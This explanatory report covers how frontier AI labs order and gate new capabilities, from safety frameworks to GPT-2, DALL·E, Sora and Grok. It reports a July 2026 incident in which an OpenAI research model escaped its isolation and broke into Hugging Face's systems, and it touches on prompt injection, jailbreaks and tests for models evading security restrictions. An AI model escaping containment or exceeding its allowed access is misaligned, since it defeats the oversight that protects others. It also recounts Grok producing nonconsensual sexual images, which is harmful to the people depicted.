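# How frontier AI labs decide the order in which new capabilities reach the public

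## How a new AI capability is released and who decides

OpenAI's Voice Engine model can copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording. In 2023, OpenAI let paying developers use the model only to turn text into speech in one of six preset voices, while a small group of partners tested voice copying.

Frontier AI labs, the few companies that build the most advanced AI systems, often release a new ability with limits on what the system can do, who may use it, or both, and loosen those limits later. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing systems early and often to learn from real use and let society adapt. The release order is the sequence in which a lab releases new abilities, loosens the limits on them, and gives new groups of users access.

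A model is the trained system itself, stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. A capability is something the system can do for a user, such as running code, imitating a voice or operating a browser. A product is the app or programming interface that the lab offers customers, with its own settings, filters and price. One model may have dozens of capabilities and a product may expose only a few of them, so a lab can release the same model several times.

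Each new capability can change the risk even though the model's weights stay the same. A chat model with a web browser reads pages written by strangers, who can try prompt injection, which means planting text in a web page, file or message that the AI reads and wrongly treats as instructions. If the model can run code, the lab needs a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the code can reach. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for the most serious risks, therefore covers some changes to existing models as well as new models. Adding a major feature, letting customers retrain the model or publishing its weights can trigger a new assessment if the change could plausibly create a danger that earlier safeguards do not address.

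### The usual steps

A new system normally goes to the lab's own researchers first, then to people outside the lab. Labs skip steps, merge them or run them at the same time, so the route below is at most typical.

| Step | Who has access | Main controls | Can the lab reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research use | Researchers | Sandbox, no internet, monitoring | Yes |
| Staff use | Employees, in their daily work | Behaviour tests, filters, monitoring | Yes |
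| Outside testing | Invited experts | Small numbers, contracts | Yes |
| Limited preview | A chosen or capped group | User vetting, usage caps, features switched off | Yes |
| Paid access | Subscribers and business customers | Price, usage caps, filters, account bans | Yes, but customers will object |
| General availability | Anyone who signs up or pays | Filters, monitoring, account bans | Yes, but customers will object |
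| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Whatever training built in, licence terms | No |

These controls fail in different ways. Switching a feature off is the most dependable because no prompt can restore it, but honest users lose it too. Vetting schemes, usually called trusted access, keep the feature available to some of them. OpenAI's examples include identity checks, established customer relationships and limits that vary by customer. Usage caps reduce the amount of harm one account can do but do little to prevent a single harmful act. Filters check each request and answer separately, and users keep finding wordings ("jailbreaks") that get past them. Monitoring often works after the fact, through investigations and bans. Labs can also change the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists "capability limitation" methods such as leaving dangerous material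 out of the training data or making the model unlearn it.

Up to general availability, the model stays on computers the lab controls, so the lab can quickly switch off a feature or close an account. It cannot recall what users have already taken away, such as a cloned recording or a working attack on a piece of software. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, the lab cannot switch off other people's copies either. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that releasing the weights may let people remove any safeguard the developer trained into the model or deployed around it. This is a strong argument for releasing downloadable weights last, if at all, but some developers publish them on launch day.

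### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). Each has two thresholds. A capability is rated High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent.

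In cybersecurity, for instance, a model reaches the High level if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. One way to reach the Critical level is to be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

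OpenAI staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that the results come close to what a determined attacker could extract, and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report and either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper study. A Safeguards Report then describes the ways this particular deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguard against each, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, request more tests, or propose tighter conditions.

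The group can only recommend, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. The framework explicitly denies the group any power to "filibuster". The board sits above the chief executive and can reverse a decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports.

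Within this procedure, only the board can stop a release the chief executive wants. Some evidence suggests that its committee does more than receive reports. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, cites trial testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed.

OpenAI set its risk thresholds before its models reached them. In April 2025, it believed that none of its models, even without safeguards, could pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported that by December the company was planning as though new models might reach the High threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI said its original framework, written largely in December 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously,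 according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. Weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time.

### The November 2026 reviews

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI tightened its requirements after an incident in July, when a research model escaped its isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The fullest account of the rules from outside OpenAI is *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

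OpenAI relies on containment during research because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Its frontier models have no internet connection during training, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

Staff use is a big step because employees work with the model outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and OpenAI's own source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it tends to behave. It also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that public users will face. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety evaluations and reviews the alarms that its monitoring raised during staff use. The most capable models are also tested by outside organisations.

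The 2025 framework already required safeguards for large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. The November rules go further, requiring a review before staff use as well as before public release. They also introduce safety cases, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, describes as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release if the evidence falls short. It is hard to tell how demanding this will be. In September OpenAI still called full safety cases an aspiration and doubted that it could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, and the same Safety Advisory Group and board committee as before oversee the stages.

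Outsiders have a limited view of this process. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

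### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Written safety policies are now common among frontier AI developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have one and lists capability thresholds among the elements the policies share. The policies differ considerably in who must approve what, and when.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centres on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and the riskiest internal ones, and must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The reports are not timed to individual launches, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They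 then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. The wording of earlier versions was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

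Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework is closer to OpenAI's. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and a lower tier of Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less severe risks. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and repeats the assessment for later versions only if they have gained enough capability to undermine the earlier reasoning. A model at a critical level needs a safety case, and the "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before release. Google does not name that function, which makes its chain of responsibility harder to follow than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Google may also skip the capability assessment for low-risk deployments, such as access for a small number of trusted testers, if the same function accepts the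 risk.

### When a rival releases first

All three labs allow a competitor's conduct to affect their own requirements. OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models in every judgement about safeguards.

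The only allowance Google's framework makes for other public models is that its assessors may consider whether a similarly capable one has weaker protections. The reasoning is that another such model would then add little risk. The framework does not require Google to announce when this argument decided a case.

Anthropic attaches more conditions. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with other developers, it must publish that comparison and describe what it did to alert the public. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report themselves. Anthropic also commits to delaying development and deployment if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

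Anthropic defends this approach by arguing that a lab which pauses alone may leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. The argument has force, but every lab can make it about every other lab, which gives the least careful one a large influence on everyone's standards. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the February rewrite, Anthropic's policy had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if others did not adhere to similar ones.

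### Thresholds do not set an order

None of the three documents prescribes an order among capabilities, such as releasing a tool for repairing software before one for attacking it. They give criteria for whether a given model or deployment is acceptable. A rough order follows from the thresholds, because a capability below High can be released without the extra safeguards, while one above it has to wait for them. The documents also show some preference for smaller audiences. OpenAI lists gradual expansion to wider groups of users as one possible safeguard, and Google treats small, private deployments as potentially much less risky than large public ones.

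Many familiar harms, such as defrauding a family with a cloned voice or making a fake nude image of a classmate, fall outside these rules because they are far less severe than thousands of deaths. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 and handles it through usage policies and misuse investigations. Decisions about voices and images have therefore rested mostly on other product policies, which lack the same two reports and thresholds.

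OpenAI's October 2026 policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calls for equipping defenders to find and fix weaknesses before offensive cyber capabilities become widely available. Deliberately giving defenders better or earlier access than likely attackers is called differential access. But the paper is a set of proposals to governments and does not bind OpenAI's next launch.

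### Capacity, law, price and competition

Safety is one of several influences on timing. A shortage of computing capacity alone can delay a release. In November 2023 OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers to ChatGPT's paid tier because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Labs often ration access by price. In February 2025 OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web for many minutes to write a report. It started with subscribers paying $200 a month and explained that each query needed a great deal of computing.

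Legal risk can lead a lab to launch a product later in some countries than in others. Google released its chatbot Bard in the European Union in July 2023, months after the United States, following questions from the Irish data protection regulator. Legal duties now also cover labs' safety procedures. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

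Competition mostly pushes labs to release earlier, and Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". These pressures make it hard to infer a lab's motives from its release schedule. A lab might start with a few thousand paying customers because it is short of chips, worried about misuse, or both, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

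## GPT-2: a text generator released in four sizes, 2019

OpenAI first wrote down its risk thresholds in 2023, but it had been releasing models in steps since GPT-2, a text generator it announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. The model could continue an opening passage for a page or more in a matching style. About half its samples on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

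AI researchers at the time normally published a paper, the code and the trained model together, but OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company feared people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money).

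OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce its work, but it hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. In February it promised only to revisit the decision in six months. In May it announced a plan called staged release, under which it would publish a family of models gradually, from smaller to larger, and study the effects after each step. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, covers all four steps.

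| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published | Credibility score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Research paper | – |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, a basic detector | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, a model-sharing agreement | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, the updated report | 6.91 |

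At each stage, OpenAI put the model's weights online for anyone to download, so it could then control only whether to release the next size. Labs now more often add features or users in stages, so the term "staged release" has become looser.

### What OpenAI learned between the steps

Starting in May, OpenAI shared the two larger models privately with partners in AI and security research. By August, four institutions were studying them. Cornell University examined whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined use by extremists. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked after someone retrained the model.

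Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the Cornell work. In results OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had generated the samples and periodically chosen some to show, as a disinformation team might, so the 72% reflects a human working with GPT-2 rather than the model alone. OpenAI said that this and similar research made it more cautious about releasing language models.

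Cornell researchers also asked people to score the credibility of text from three of the four sizes, with the results in the table. The largest model scored only 0.19 points above the next largest, which was already public, and OpenAI cited this small gap as a reason to release the largest model. This is a fair way to judge the extra risk of a single release. But the gap between the May and August models was 0.65 points, more than three times as large. A lab that compares each model only with the previous one can add a lot of risk through a series of increases that each look small.

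The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, training it further on specialised text, to produce propaganda for four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. They showed that an extremist group could do the same, but did not find one that had. MIT Technology Review credited the partners with quantifying threats that had been speculative. The studies did this for fake news, but they did not cover every misuse on OpenAI's list. Jack Clark, who worked on the release at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, has since said that the company warned about online impersonation without running an experiment to support the warning.

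Detecting GPT-2's text proved difficult. OpenAI fine-tuned an existing language model, RoBERTa, to distinguish text by the largest GPT-2 from the web pages used in GPT-2's training, and the detector caught about 95% of the GPT-2 text. In August the company had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. Small error rates matter because a detector also has to check a great deal of human writing. One that wrongly flagged 5% of human posts would flag 50,000 in every million, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1%. Attackers could also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model or changing how it picks words. OpenAI concluded that platforms would need to combine detectors with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as information about the account that posted the text.

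OpenAI gave better detection of generated text as one reason to publish the full model. Text from larger models was harder to recognise, but detectors trained on it became more accurate. Researchers had had samples of that text since May, but with the weights they could generate more, using a wider range of settings, which made detectors more reliable. Attackers also benefited, because they could test their text against the detector OpenAI had published.

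The company also looked for signs of abuse and found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but nobody writing code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

### Other groups caught up

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had yet published a full-size model, and several held back on purpose. Hugging Face chose not to release a large version. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the larger versions of Grover, their similar model, while they studied how to detect its output. OpenAI took this as evidence that developers could coordinate, though with difficulty.

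Although other developers released larger models between August and November, OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release. By then, withholding the 1.5-billion-parameter model probably prevented very little.

OpenAI had chosen its own partners, which gave it some control over who examined the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Without such a board, outside auditors might worry that a developer would end their access if they published unflattering results.

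### Why so little misuse appeared

The lack of observed misuse has three possible explanations. The delay may have prevented misuse by keeping the best model from abusers while others prepared. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth abusing. Or people may have abused it without OpenAI noticing.

OpenAI was certainly in a poor position to notice misuse. Anyone could run the published models on a private computer, so the company could see only what people discussed or posted in public, and it admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. It also had little time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, but OpenAI published its findings just after the last GPT-2 model came out.

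The company found far more misuse with GPT-3, the successor it began offering in June 2020. GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's computers, and outside developers sent it requests over the internet. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse it. Many had purposes other than the political disinformation that OpenAI had worried about most, such as promoting dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propagandists had written long articles, but a pilot study found that the cap had little effect on violations. GPT-3 was also a better model than GPT-2, which may account for some of the abuse. The comparison therefore can't show that GPT-2 was misused in secret, but it makes OpenAI's failure to find misuse in 2019 less reassuring.

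The best evidence that GPT-2 was too weak to cause much harm is Clark's 2024 retrospective in *Import AI 375*. He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later. He thought abuse had grown once products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to use, and that the most disruptive use was probably one not on the list, cheap text written to make money online. If the delay had been holding back a wave of abuse, that wave should have followed the full release in November 2019, but Clark does not describe one. This is one insider's recollection, without a count of incidents, but it makes GPT-2's weakness the most likely of the three explanations. The delay could still have helped in less visible ways, such as by getting researchers to start on detection earlier.

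Clark also suspects that withholding GPT-2 spurred other groups to build and publish their own versions to "prove us wrong", and that an ordinary open release would have led to fewer copies. He offers no direct evidence, and one of his examples is Grover, whose developers were themselves cautious about releasing it. His point about falling training costs is harder to dispute. He roughly estimates that training GPT-2 cost no more than $100,000 in 2019 and $250 to $500 five years later. If costs fall that fast, withholding a model can do little more than delay others from building their own.

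### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI's later policy assumes that a lab can learn things from real use that it cannot learn from research. OpenAI gave GPT-3 to a small group first, tried riskier uses with a few customers, and ended the waiting list once it was more confident that it could catch misuse. It learned only from a trial with customers that the length cap, which had seemed sensible in advance, did little.

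OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) sets out the full argument. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any mental task as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, a lab can learn little about the dangerous system from today's systems, and can only practise by treating them with more caution than they need. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, releasing each system should make the next one safer, because the two are similar enough for a lab to learn from the first one's failures, and society can adapt gradually.

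The argument depends on three conditions: the steps are small, the lab sees what goes wrong, and people can recover from the early mistakes. GPT-2 clearly met only the last. OpenAI does not assume that all three will always hold. It writes that future risks may become unacceptable even given the benefits, and that it might then limit a model to trusted users or release only tools that the AI has made.

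### The 2025 dispute over GPT-2

The same document used GPT-2 as its example of OpenAI's old thinking, when the company treated a system with "outsized caution relative to [its] apparent power". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had worked on the release and objected publicly. According to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that this was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He also said that none of it had assumed AGI would arrive suddenly.

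The documents from 2019 support Brundage on this. OpenAI cited fake news, spam and abuse as reasons for caution, and described staged release as a way to evaluate each model's impact before publishing the next. Clark remembers that GPT-2 made the team think of the stronger models anyone could build by scaling it up, which is close to the gradual view that OpenAI says it adopted later. OpenAI has a better case that the caution was excessive, since Clark also concluded that the dangers were further off than the team had thought. Even so, a precaution can be reasonable when nobody knows how large the danger is. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a response to the 2025 document, argues that the worries look silly only in hindsight.

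Brundage cared about the history because he thought the document used it to treat concerns as alarmist and to demand "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before a lab holds anything back. GPT-2 shows the difficulty with that standard, because OpenAI could not have produced such evidence in February 2019 even if the danger was real.

Other critics addressed the new approach itself. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a lab releases models very often with minor changes each time, but that some of OpenAI's systems could differ greatly from earlier ones. He did not think the company had shown that its new standards were better than its old ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, warned that gradual rollouts could expose the public to harmful capabilities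 before the lab had fully dealt with them.

### When does staging help?

Trager worries that the steps may be too large. The opposite objection is that they are usually too small for staging to matter. If a new model is only slightly better than those already public, a would-be abuser gains little from it, and a slow rollout delays access for honest users with almost no benefit. GPT-2's final step looked much like this. Staging also adds less if a lab can reliably measure dangerous capabilities before release and block misuse afterwards.

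A small improvement can still matter a great deal near a dangerous threshold, because a model that almost manages to carry out a serious attack may need only a slight gain to succeed. A staged release can also reveal, while few people have access, a danger that the lab's tests missed. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to try to identify dangerous thresholds in advance, but such predictions can be wrong. The GPT-2 team predicted the right misuses but expected them too early, and a lab could as easily expect them too late.

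The lab also has to be willing to act on what it finds. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* supports iterative deployment only if the lab uses it partly to work out when to stop. It would allow bolder releases when the developer keeps the weights and can switch the model off. In August 2019, OpenAI said that signs of abuse or a partner's findings could change its plan for the largest GPT-2 model. Neither changed the plan, so the release doesn't show whether OpenAI would have stopped.

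## Image and video generation, 2022–2026

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size. For DALL·E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, it instead kept the model on its own computers and controlled who could use it and what they could do with human faces. Access grew from a few hundred chosen users to more than three million between April and November 2022.

### DALL·E 2, from preview to open sign-up

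In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL-E 2. One of their main suggestions was to start with trusted users only, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), and OpenAI did so. About 400 employees, board members, and hand-picked academics and artists had access at first, and none of them could use the pictures commercially. Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, told Vox that a small trial was worthwhile because "there's a lot you can't predict". He also said some researchers were keen to release the system because "they were seeing that others were catching up".

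OpenAI asked these early users not to share realistic pictures that included faces. On 18 May it began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. Jang (2022) wrote in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that "learning from real-world use is an important part of our commitment" to responsible deployment, and that OpenAI hoped to speed up as it gained confidence in its safety system. Users had made over three million images by then. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations, or at most 1.5 in every 10,000 images downloaded or shared. This rate is only partly reassuring, because it covers a small group that OpenAI had largely picked and counts only the violations OpenAI caught.

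In June OpenAI let testers share realistic faces of people who do not exist. In an email reported by Vice, the company credited two new safeguards against deceptive images.

The paid beta followed on 20 July. OpenAI started inviting a million people from the waiting list, gave them a monthly allowance of free images, sold them more, and let them use the results commercially. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), the system rejected uploaded photos containing realistic faces and attempts to depict celebrities and politicians, again to prevent deceptive content. OpenAI had relied partly on a request when there were only 400 trusted users, but for the beta it enforced these restrictions in software. In a separate post, OpenAI wrote that better filters and monitoring had "helped us gain confidence in the ability to invite more users".

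OpenAI lifted the block on photos of faces on 19 September. Its email to users, reproduced in *Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back* (Nono.MA, 2022), described uses that the block had restricted. People wanted to try hairstyles on themselves and change the backgrounds of family photos, and a reconstructive surgeon had been using DALL·E to help patients visualise results. OpenAI attributed the timing to "improvements in our safety system", meaning filters that were better at rejecting sexual, political and violent requests, and new ways of detecting misuse. Users still needed the consent of anyone whose photo they uploaded, but the email described no way of checking this.

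On 28 September 2022, OpenAI ended the waiting list for DALL·E. By then, more than 1.5 million people were making over two million images a day. OpenAI gave its reason in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022): "Learning from real-world use has allowed us to improve our safety systems". On 3 November, OpenAI let developers start building DALL·E into their own apps (*DALL·E API now available in public beta*, 2022).

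OpenAI moved carefully from lower to higher risk. It allowed imaginary faces first, and allowed edits to photos of real people only after it had improved its filters. How much it learned at each step is less clear. It published a violation rate in May, when the users were few and trusted, but not in its July and September announcements, so outsiders had to trust that the filters had improved.

### One capability, three kinds of release

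In May 2022, while DALL·E 2 was in preview, Google announced a rival called Imagen but released neither the code nor a public demonstration. People who compared the two systems' images side by side preferred Imagen's, so Google was withholding a model at least as good as the one OpenAI was offering to a limited number of users. In *Imagen*, Google Research gave the risk of misuse as one reason and the training data as another. Part of that data came from a collection of web images known to contain pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In early tests, Google found that Imagen favoured people with lighter skin and tended to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. The company said it would look for a way to balance outside auditing against the risks of unrestricted access.

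Stability AI, a start-up, went much further than either company. It first gave its Stable Diffusion model to researchers, when more than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day, according to its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) wrote that the one crucial difference from DALL·E was that "they released the whole thing". Stability AI put the weights online for everyone on 22 August, and the model ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

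Within about four months, three companies introduced image generators and kept very different amounts of control over them. The public could read about one, join a waitlist for another and download the third.

Google kept full control over its own model, Imagen, but couldn't control what other developers released. It had also published its research, and Stability AI credited insights from Imagen and DALL·E 2 in building Stable Diffusion. Withholding a model while describing how it works may therefore do little to slow others down. OpenAI had recognized a similar problem in its risk document, which Vox quotes as acknowledging that even a harmless preview could lead others to invest more in similar technology.

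OpenAI could still change DALL·E's limits after release, and in 2022 it did so several times.

Stability AI kept almost no control over how people used its image generator, Stable Diffusion. *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two protections: a licence that made ethical and legal use "your responsibility", and a safety classifier that filtered out unwanted pictures. The classifier was on by default, but users could "readily" adjust it. Neither protection could stop a determined person, because the classifier ran on that person's own computer. The AI Incident Database records that people were using a leaked copy of the model to make pornographic fakes of celebrities in August 2022, the month of the public release.

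Stability AI added restrictions in Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. It removed sexual images from the training data and made celebrities harder to depict, Fortune (2022) reported. But people could keep using the old version, and anyone could retrain either one. By 2025 there were almost 35,000 publicly downloadable variants of image models made to depict particular people, and 96% of them targeted women, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025). Their makers built them on Stable Diffusion and Flux, a later model. Making one took as few as 20 photos of the target and 15 minutes on a high-end home computer. Many listings indicated that the purpose was to make intimate images without consent.

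OpenAI restored face editing four weeks after the Stable Diffusion weights came out. Gizmodo thought OpenAI had been relatively conservative about faces, probably to avoid adding to the pornographic fakes people were making with less restrictive tools. OpenAI did not mention competition in its email, but competition may have been a factor, since the block protected fewer people once a free alternative existed.

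### Real people in GPT-4o and Sora

OpenAI kept its general ban on pictures of public figures longer, until March 2025, when it launched the image generator built into GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Adult public figures could now appear in pictures unless they asked OpenAI to leave them out. Joanne Jang, who had written the May 2022 update and by now led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained that the company was moving from blanket refusals to rules aimed at preventing real-world harm. She wrote that pictures of public figures have legitimate uses in news and satire, and that OpenAI did not want to decide who was important enough to deserve protection. She also argued that the harm refusals do is easy to overlook, because nobody sees the worthwhile pictures that people never get to make.

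That argument is fair for cartoons of presidents, but it leaves the people depicted to find out that the list exists and ask to be on it. OpenAI kept stricter limits, especially on nudity and graphic violence, when a user supplied a photo of a real person.

OpenAI was slower with video. It showed its Sora model in February 2024 but gave access only to safety testers and a group of artists, designers and filmmakers. Paying ChatGPT subscribers got Sora that December. Only some of them could upload footage of people, and OpenAI said it would extend the feature as it improved its protections against deepfakes.

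In September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2 with an invitation-only social app in the United States and Canada. The app's rules required living people to give permission before they could appear in videos. Users who wanted to appear recorded a short clip of their face and voice, which the app used to verify their identity and copy their likeness. They then chose who could put them in a video and could withdraw permission later. This is much stronger than the 2022 rule, under which OpenAI only told users to get consent. It resembles the separation of preset voices from voice cloning, because in both cases the sensitive step is copying a particular person.

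Complaints soon revealed gaps in the permission rule. OpenAI had allowed videos of dead historical figures, who could not record a clip to give permission. After users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI paused depictions of him in October at his estate's request, and let representatives of other recently deceased public figures ask for the same. The living actor Bryan Cranston also appeared in Sora videos without his permission. OpenAI expressed regret and strengthened its safeguards. In March 2026 it announced that it was closing the app, so the public used Sora under the permission rule for only about six months.

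### Grok and the photographs on X

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has an account on Musk's social network, X, and publicly answers users who mention it in a reply. In December 2025 xAI rolled out a feature that let people edit pictures this way. A user could reply to a stranger's photo with an instruction, and Grok would post the altered photo in the same thread. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) gives "put her in a bikini" as one example of such an instruction.

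*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how a single reply on X replaced the four steps previously needed to make and share a fake sexual image of a real person: finding a capable tool, uploading a photo of the target, generating the picture in private and posting it.

xAI had had some warning. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media from May 2025 that Grok would remove women's clothes in public on X. In August xAI nevertheless added a "Spicy Mode" meant for sexual content, according to TechSpot. The terms of service did prohibit sexual images of people without their consent, and X promised to remove illegal material and ban those responsible. These measures work mostly after the harm. Before it, there seems to have been very little. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group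 AI Forensics, found Grok obeying openly sexual requests about teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves, as well as requests for Nazi and Islamic State imagery.

Use of Grok to make images rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that Grok posted over 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. The table shows the investigation's estimate of how many were sexual, along with three other estimates. The Center for Countering Digital Hate is a British nonprofit that studies online abuse.

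| Who counted | Period | Sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | A person in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised image of a woman | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to about 8 January | 20,000 images | A sexual pose, underwear or swimwear, or sexualised fluids | 65%, or about 3 million |
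| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations with an image | A request for an intimate image of a real person that Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

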